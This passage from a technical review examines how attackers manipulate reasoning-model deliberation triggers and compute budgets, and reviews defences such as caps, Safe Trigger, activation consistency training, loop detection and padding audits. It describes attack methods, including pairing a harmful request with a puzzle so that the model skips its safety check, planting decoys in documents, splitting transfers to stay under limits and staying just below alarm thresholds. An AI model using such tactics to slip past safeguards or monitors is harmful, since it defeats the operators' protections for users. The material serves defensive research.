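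That repair works poorly for text, because an attacker can change one word and get a new draw. The operator could instead draw once per account per day. An attacker with one account would then have a 10% chance of reaching the fast path that day, instead of a 65% chance of reaching it at least once in ten tries. The expected number of fast answers is the same, so this helps only against an attacker who needs just one success.

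Randomness does more when a caught attempt has consequences. Let f be the chance of fast handling on each try, and b the chance that the operator closes the account after a slow one. An attacker who keeps trying reaches the fast path before losing the account with probability

f / (f + (1 − f) · b).

With f at 10%, the attacker always gets fast handling eventually if b is zero. The probability falls to 53% if b is 10%, 18% if b is 50%, and 10% if the operator closes the account every time. In that last case, if a new account costs $20, the attacker pays $200 on average for each fast handling. But the slow path must first recognise the attempt, which is hard when the attacker hides the request's purpose, and an operator who closes accounts this readily will also lose honest customers.

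These figures measure how often requests get fast handling, not how often they get harmful answers. In OpenAI's test with human attackers, each new attempt succeeded about 9% of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 4% at the highest. At those rates, ten independent attempts have a 34% chance of at least one success when every request gets the highest effort, and a 37% chance when a random tenth get the lowest. A random trigger would then save 9% of the cost and raise the attacker's chance of success by three percentage points.

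Other evidence favours randomness. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang 2018, not the Yang who compared models with reasoning on and off) added randomness to both the training and the use of detectors for spam and network intrusion, which made them harder to evade. Randomness can help against an attacker who has to guess which features a detector uses, but it hurts against one who can resubmit. Lucas and colleagues also found some benefit. One of their three defences, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%.

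### Cues that the attacker cannot write

A trigger can rely on information that the application controls, such as the account tier or the type of task, but a tester should still ask who can set each cue. An attacker may buy or steal an account of the right tier. A task label is trustworthy if it comes from the button a customer pressed, but less so if a classifier inferred it from the customer's words.

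Trusted cues are often uninformative, which limits how much routing can save. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* gives an example in which a cheap model is right 90% of the time, an expensive one is right 99% of the time, and nothing distinguishes one request from another. To be right 98% of the time overall, the operator must send 89% of the traffic to the expensive model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much, routing cuts the bill by only about a tenth.

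The paper also explains why some types of request need a fixed rule. Suppose a cheap model is right on 99% of all traffic but wrong on every question about one kind of medication interaction. The high average hides that failure. A rule that always sends such questions to the strong model prevents it, as long as the attacker can't relabel them.

Agents offer better cues, because much of the harm they can do comes from their actions. Software outside the model can check each proposed action and require slow handling above a certain level of risk, as in the bank example. An attacker who knows the rule can stay below a $1,000 limit by making ten transfers of $500, so the rule has to count totals. The attacker can also alter a script that the agent runs, because the command to run it stays the same. The rule doesn't cover harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon. A hostile document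 might also make an agent propose one risky action after another, each of which triggers another round of reasoning.

### Triggers trained into the model

A developer can instead train the model to start a safety check itself. In Miao and colleagues' Safe Trigger method, the model finishes its reasoning and, if the request seems risky, writes a short safety analysis before it answers. The analysis covers the request, whether the reasoning took the risk into account, and how the model should answer. The researchers trained the model on 30,000 examples, split equally among ordinary, harmful and jailbreak requests, and included the analysis only in the harmful and jailbreak examples. They then trained it to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, and safe answers with the check over safe answers without it.

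Across four open models, the average success rate fell from 27.21% to 7.79% for jailbreaks and from 16.22% to 3.63% for plain harmful requests. The rate of wrongful refusals of harmless questions hardly changed (3.5% before and 3.6% after), and scores on general tasks also stayed about the same.

The results behind the average vary widely. On WildJailbreak, attack success against a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 32.45% to 1.45%, but against Qwen3-32B it fell only from 35.40% to 27.10%. The jailbreak examples used in training also came from WildJailbreak, so the method had an advantage on that test. The other two jailbreak tests probably used 50 requests each, since all their scores are even percentages, yet each counts as much as WildJailbreak in the average.

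The model ran the check on nearly all harmful and jailbreak requests and on almost no ordinary ones. Miao and colleagues appear to have measured this on their default 8-billion-parameter model, and 17.75% of WildJailbreak attempts still succeeded against that model. If the check ran almost every time, most of the successful attempts got a harmful answer even though the trigger had worked.

Because the check comes after the reasoning, it can use far more information than a lightweight router can, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reasoning. The researchers used existing jailbreaks and did not train an attacker to keep the check from appearing. A tester should train one, and should also find out whether the check still runs when an attacker has made the model skip its reasoning.

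### Training against disguise

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained attackers against their own defence. Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it, and teaches a model to treat the second like the first. The output-level form trains the model to write the same reasoning and answer for both. The activation-level form trains the model's internal state on the disguised request to be closer to its state on the plain one, at the last few tokens (typically about six) before it starts to reason.

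For each defended model, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write jailbreaks. This adaptive attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful task, and the task counted as broken if any attempt worked. The table compares its success rates with those of a fixed set of jailbreaks.

| Model | No defence, adaptive attacker | Activation-level, fixed attacks | Activation-level, adaptive attacker | Output-level, fixed attacks | Output-level, adaptive attacker |
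|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 4.5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2% | 14% | 51% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 11% | 33% | 14% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

On Phi-4-reasoning, output-level training stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker still broke 15% of the tasks. Activation-level training held up better on every model except GPT-OSS-20B, where the two methods tied.

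The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks was much larger for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. On Qwen3-8B, activation-level training cut the success rate of standard injections from 45–74% to less than 3%, but an attacker trained against the defended model, with eight tries per task, succeeded on 59% of tasks. On Gemma, standard injections succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, but the trained attacker succeeded on at least 96% of tasks.

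Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning that argued for complying. The models with activation-level training still refused at least 98% of the time, which suggests that their decision to refuse no longer depended on the reasoning. If so, an attacker who manipulates a deliberation trigger to cut the reasoning short should gain little, because the fast path would refuse nearly as often as the slow one. The experiments didn't compare the two paths, so this remains a prediction.

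The training lowered MMLU scores by about three to eight points. The researchers didn't test attackers who could see the model's parameters, or agents that use tools. A developer could try the same approach on a router by training it to give a disguised request the same score as the plain version, which would shrink Δ. RerouteGuard, the detector described earlier, also learned from pairs of requests, but it flags altered requests without changing their scores.

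### Always reasoning

Sending every request to the slow path removes the trigger, so an attacker can no longer choose the path. The operator loses the savings from fast answers, which depend on the share of requests the trigger was already sending to the slow path. If a slow answer costs 10 units and a fast one costs 1, a trigger that sends 10% of requests to the slow path saves 81% of the cost, while one that sends 80% saves only 18%. The 18% saving may not justify testing and defending a trigger.

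Always reasoning makes inflation attacks easier, since a hostile puzzle no longer has to get past a trigger to reach the slow path. It also increases harm from models that comply with harmful requests more often when they reason, and it can't guarantee long reasoning from a model that decides for itself how long to reason.

An operator can instead apply the rule to only part of the traffic. A bank could reason about every request that might end in a payment and let a lightweight trigger handle the rest. Knowing this rule wouldn't help an attacker steal money unless the fast path can also make payments.

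## Limiting and monitoring reasoning while it runs

No matter how well a trigger resists attack, some hostile requests will reach the slow path, because an unanswerable puzzle looks as difficult as a legitimate one. The operator then has to limit the damage while the model reasons and detect afterwards that something went wrong.

### What a hard cap guarantees

If no reply can exceed C tokens and an ordinary reply averages m, an attack can multiply the average reply by at most

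C / m.

Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack drives a model to its limit, the reported factor approaches this ratio, so it depends on the operator's settings. Many operators set the limit far higher than they need. Gu and colleagues cite a count in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation takes.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, replies averaged about 1,200 tokens for factual questions and about 11,900 for competition mathematics problems. A cap of 10,000 tokens would cut off the average mathematics problem, yet an attacker could still make a factual reply about eight times as long. Any cap high enough for the average mathematics problem to finish would let an attacker lengthen a factual reply about tenfold.

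If a share a of all requests are hostile, the total token bill rises by a factor of at most

1 + a · (C / m − 1),

which is about 1.7 when a is 10% and C / m is 8.3. For the subscriber in the earlier example, who sends 3,000 hostile puzzles a month, the cap would lower the provider's cost from $563 to at most $300.

Gu and colleagues compare caps with filters. An attacker can keep revising a text until a filter misses it, but this doesn't work against a cap, which applies whatever the text says. Caps can also cut off honest users' long requests, and the operator decides how many. They work well where the amount of work has a natural limit, such as the number of objects in a road scene. Reasoning has no such limit, because nobody knows how hard the next honest question will be.

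Softer controls, including effort settings, lower the average length of reasoning but don't guarantee a maximum. Gu and colleagues cite an instruction to reason concisely that cut replies by about 48%, and a training method, CoT-Valve, that shortened reasoning on school mathematics from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy. They add that these methods have not yet been shown to withstand attackers who adapt to them.

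### Caps that vary with the task

An operator can set a separate cap for each type of task. The table uses the averages above, with 3,000 tokens for factual questions and 30,000 for mathematics.

| Cap | Most an attacker can inflate a factual question | Mathematics problem of average length |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 for everything | 8× | Cut off |
| 30,000 for everything | 25× | Finishes |
| 3,000 or 30,000, task type set by the application | 2.5× | Finishes |
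| 3,000 or 30,000, task type inferred from the text | 25× | Finishes if labelled correctly |

A cap that varies by task helps only if the attacker can't choose the task label. A classifier that infers the task from the user's words is a second deliberation trigger, with the same weaknesses as the first. A hostile user can make a request look like mathematics to get the larger allowance. Planted text could get an honest user's hard problem labelled as a factual question, so that the model runs out of tokens before it finishes.

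### Time limits and shared budgets

A time limit suits a robot or a live service, where the harm comes from waiting. But the amount of reasoning it allows depends on how busy the machine is. At 50 tokens a second, a 60-second limit allows 3,000 tokens. If an attack slows generation to half that speed, the same limit allows 1,500, and some honest requests that normally finish will fail. A token cap stays the same whatever the load, so an operator who shares machines among customers needs both.

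A hostile tool can get around a limit on each reply by triggering more replies, so an agent also needs a budget for the whole task, counting the input it re-reads.

The position of a limit also matters, because a limit cannot reduce work done before it takes effect. Gu and colleagues describe a guard for software that tracks objects in a vehicle's camera images. The guard cut tracking time under attack from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. In a different tracker, which compared the objects' appearance before the guard acted, that comparison took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds. Similarly, a cap on a language model's output does not limit the computation needed to read a very long prompt.

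Per-user budgets stop one account from using all the capacity, but they don't stop an attacker with many accounts. Gu and colleagues report a test of an attack called GateDrain on a cascade in which a small model on a device passes uncertain inputs to a larger one in the cloud. The attack raised demand on the cloud model to only 2.16 times its usual level. Because the service was already near capacity, the delay that 1% of honest requests exceeded grew by between 2.3 and 12.8 times.

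The defence, Bounded Escalation, gave each source its own allowance and set aside capacity for logged-in users. This protected those users, but a flood of fake accounts could still overload the rest of the service. Adding one shared limit for all users who had not logged in cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 0.085 seconds. But it also raised the share of honest requests rejected in that group from 2.8% to 52.1%.

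Another approach is to schedule requests by how much computation they are expected to need, and to make a model more likely to end a reply that has run too long. Gu and colleagues report that one such system, PD3F, increased the number of requests a service could handle under attack by up to 500% across six models. An operator would also need to know how many long answers to legitimate requests the system ended early.

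### When a reply reaches the cap

When a Claude reply reaches its token limit, it stops and carries a notice saying so. Anthropic advises developers to raise the limit if the request needed the reasoning, or lower the effort setting if it didn't. During an attack, raising the limit lets the attacker make the model use more tokens, so a developer should first check whether the requests that reached it share an account, a document or a tool.

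The application must then decide what to do with the unfinished request.

When the reasoning reaches its token cap, the software can stop it and have the model answer from what it has, using tokens held back for the answer. This is often best for a legitimate hard question, since partial reasoning may be enough. But it could let an attacker use inflation to cause suppression. The attacker puts a harmful request next to a puzzle, and the model uses up its allowance on the puzzle and answers the harmful request with little reasoning. This attack is inferred from how caps work, not from a measured result.

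The closest evidence comes from Bounded Escalation. When the shared budget ran out, rejected requests fell back to the fast path, a small model on the device, and estimated accuracy for honest users dropped from 89.7% to 85.5%. The test included no harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether exhausting the budget would also help such requests get past safeguards.

Whether the puzzle can prevent the safety check probably depends on when the model checks for danger. If the check comes in the first few sentences of reasoning, the model reaches the puzzle too late for it to interfere. Miao and colleagues' Safe Trigger, described in the previous section, has the model write its safety analysis after the reasoning, so a cap that forces an immediate answer could cause the model to skip the check. Operators using such a method should reserve tokens for both the check and the answer.

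A tester can compare three versions of each harmful request: alone, with harmless filler, and with a puzzle of the same length as the filler, meant to use up the reasoning limit. If the puzzle version produces more harmful answers, the tester should separate the replies that reached the limit from those that didn't. A rise only among replies that reached the limit would suggest that cutting the reasoning short caused the harmful answers, though the puzzle may also have distracted the model in some other way.

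Refusing avoids a hurried answer but gives the attacker an easy way to deny service. A decoy in a shared document would make the assistant refuse everyone who asks about that document. Automatic retries make this worse. With a cap of 10,000 tokens and two retries, one request can use 30,000 tokens and still produce nothing, so the bound becomes 3C / m.

**Handing over to a person** is the safest choice for a single request but the easiest to overload. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends five minutes on each case, a handover costs $2.50. At the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, the 10,000 tokens that triggered it cost 10 cents. An attacker who pushes 300 requests over the cap in a day creates 25 hours of review work, and honest users' cases wait in the same queue.

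When reasoning reaches its cap, the system should decide whether to answer based on what the answer can trigger. The bank's assistant in the previous section could still answer a question about a savings account, but it could refuse a payment request or pass it to a member of staff. In effect, a capped reply would get only the permissions of the fast path, so a thief would gain nothing by exhausting the budget. A hostile document could still delay legitimate payments.

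### Recognising a loop from the inside

An operator could save more tokens by stopping useless reasoning before it reaches the cap. Most published methods for shortening reasoning are designed to save money on ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues found few defences built for reasoning that never ends in their survey of resource attacks. In September 2026, some of the same researchers proposed a way to detect such reasoning.

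As a model writes each token, it gives different weights, called attention, to the earlier parts of the text. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention a model gives to the prompt with the attention it gives to its own output. The paper sorted replies into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and looping. Excessive reflection means more than five rounds of reconsidering that add little after the model has a complete solution. In looping, the model repeats the same words until it reaches the length limit.

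The clearest signal was how similarly the model spread its attention over words that appear in both the prompt and the output. In normal replies, the two patterns are much alike. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their similarity, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.81 for direct answers and 0.71 for useful reflection, compared with 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping.

The signal was weaker on GLM-4.7-Flash, where looping replies scored 0.75, close to normal ones. For such cases the detector, RADAR, also measures how attention shifts between prompt and output as the reply grows. Zhang and colleagues describe this measure as the share of attention on the prompt, but their printed formula adds up attention to the output, so anyone rebuilding the detector should check the code.

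RADAR assigned the right state 89.8% of the time across five open models. Its highest score, 93.8% on GLM-4.7-Flash, is doubtful. RADAR classified every reply to one attack on that model as excessive reflection, although all of them ended normally. Zhang and colleagues write that they counted such replies as normal, yet they report these classifications as 100% correct.

RADAR's warning often came early. The table shows the average token position at which it gave a bad outcome at least a 50% or 90% chance, and the point at which the repetition began.

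| Attack | 50% chance | 90% chance | Repetition begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recur (provokes repeated reflection) | 75 | 1,911 | 994 |
| LoopLLM (provokes repeated text) | 997 | 2,461 | 2,141 |
| Questions with a missing premise | 450 | 1,599 | 4,447 |

An operator who waited for 90% certainty would have acted too late against the first two attacks. But the averages include only successful attacks, and Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy at different thresholds near the end of each reply. These results don't show how many honest replies an early warning would interrupt.

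RADAR responds to a warning by shifting the model's attention back towards the normal pattern, without ending the reply. This lowered the share of attacked replies that looped from 37.0% to 27.2%, while accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%. The effect on looping was strongest on LoopLLM, where the rate fell from 34.4% to 12.8%. It was weakest on questions with a missing premise, where the rate fell from 60.8% to 52.8%. Operators may most need help with these questions, because they resemble the unanswerable puzzles that are the most likely attack on current commercial models.

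Two simpler methods did better at stopping loops on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Method | Attacked replies that looped | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| AUSteer, which adjusts the model's internal activations | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Blocking any repeated sequence of three tokens | 0% | 58.4% |

Blocking repeats removed every loop but lowered accuracy by eight points, probably because a correct solution often has to restate an equation or a name. It also can't stop a model that rambles without repeating itself, which happens with many puzzles. The comparison includes loop counts but not the number of tokens each method saved.

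Zhang and colleagues did not test RADAR against an attacker who knew about it. The method also needs the model's attention weights, so a developer who rents access to a commercial model can't use it.

### Alarms for unusual length

A developer without access to the model's internals can watch the token counts. Long replies are the easier case to detect. If the developer flags the longest 1% of replies for each type of task, 10,000 ordinary requests will produce about 100 false alarms, too many to investigate by hand. As with routers, grouping the flagged replies by account helps. If requests were independent, only about one honest account in 1,000 would have three or more flagged replies among 20.

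Grouping the replies that reached the cap by document or tool can reveal an attack that account records miss. If most of those replies used the same web page, a decoy on that page is a likely cause, even if each affected user sent only one ordinary question.

An attacker can stay just below this alarm's threshold, as with the router alarm. If the longest 1% of factual answers exceed 5,000 tokens, the attacker can keep each reply at 4,900, about four times the average. The alarm then limits the attacker's replies as a lower cap would, but without cutting off anyone's answer.

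Zaremba and colleagues proposed an alarm for unusually short reasoning. This alarm is harder to set, because the estimate of how much reasoning a request needed may depend on the same cues that caused the trigger to choose wrongly.

An operator can avoid the estimate by running the slow path afterwards on a random sample of fast-path requests, such as 1%, and comparing the results. If a fast answer costs 1 unit and a slow one 10, as before, and 10% of requests take the slow path, this raises the total cost by about 5%. If an attacker gets 100 harmful requests onto the fast path, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one. The check happens after the user has received the answer, and it finds only requests that the slow path recognises as harmful.

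### Attack or padding?

Customers have less information than operators. They can usually see the provider's count of the reasoning tokens they paid for, but not the full reasoning. If that count doubles, the cause might be a hostile document, harder questions, a change to the model or its settings, or a provider padding the reasoning to earn more.

The audit in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* addresses a simpler version of this problem, in which the customer can see all the output. The paper tests five ways a provider could pad answers. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long on all four open models tested, while accuracy fell by less than two points on average.

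They also found that once one padding method has made the model much less likely to stop, a second method adds little. The audit therefore sends each of 20 questions twice, once as written and once with a request for a longer answer. The second answer should be much longer if the service is honest, but only slightly longer, or even shorter, if the service already pads its answers.

The audit's alarm rate averaged 85.1% across providers that pad anything from none to all of their requests, so that figure isn't the chance of catching a particular provider. False alarms averaged less than 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model when the provider added a harmless instruction to be helpful.

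The researchers then audited 15 services that offered GPT models, and the audit flagged seven. They stress that a flag isn't proof, because they couldn't see how any service was set up. Another reason for caution is that all seven were among the 11 services advertising models newer than GPT-4o mini, which the other four advertised. Newer models may respond less to a request for a longer answer, and the researchers had chosen the audit's thresholds using open models. Six of the seven flagged services also scored exactly 3, the lowest score that raises an alarm.

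This audit can't detect padding in hidden reasoning because it relies on customers seeing every token they pay for. The researchers cite other audits for hidden reasoning, some of which need the provider's cooperation.

A customer can narrow down the cause by regularly sending a fixed set of clean requests. If their token counts stay level while the cost of live traffic rises, the live inputs are the likelier cause, and the customer can resend some of them without the retrieved documents. If the counts for the clean requests rise too, something has probably changed on the provider's side, but the customer still can't tell padding from a new model version that reasons for longer. A cap on output limits the charge in either case but doesn't show who made the reply longer.
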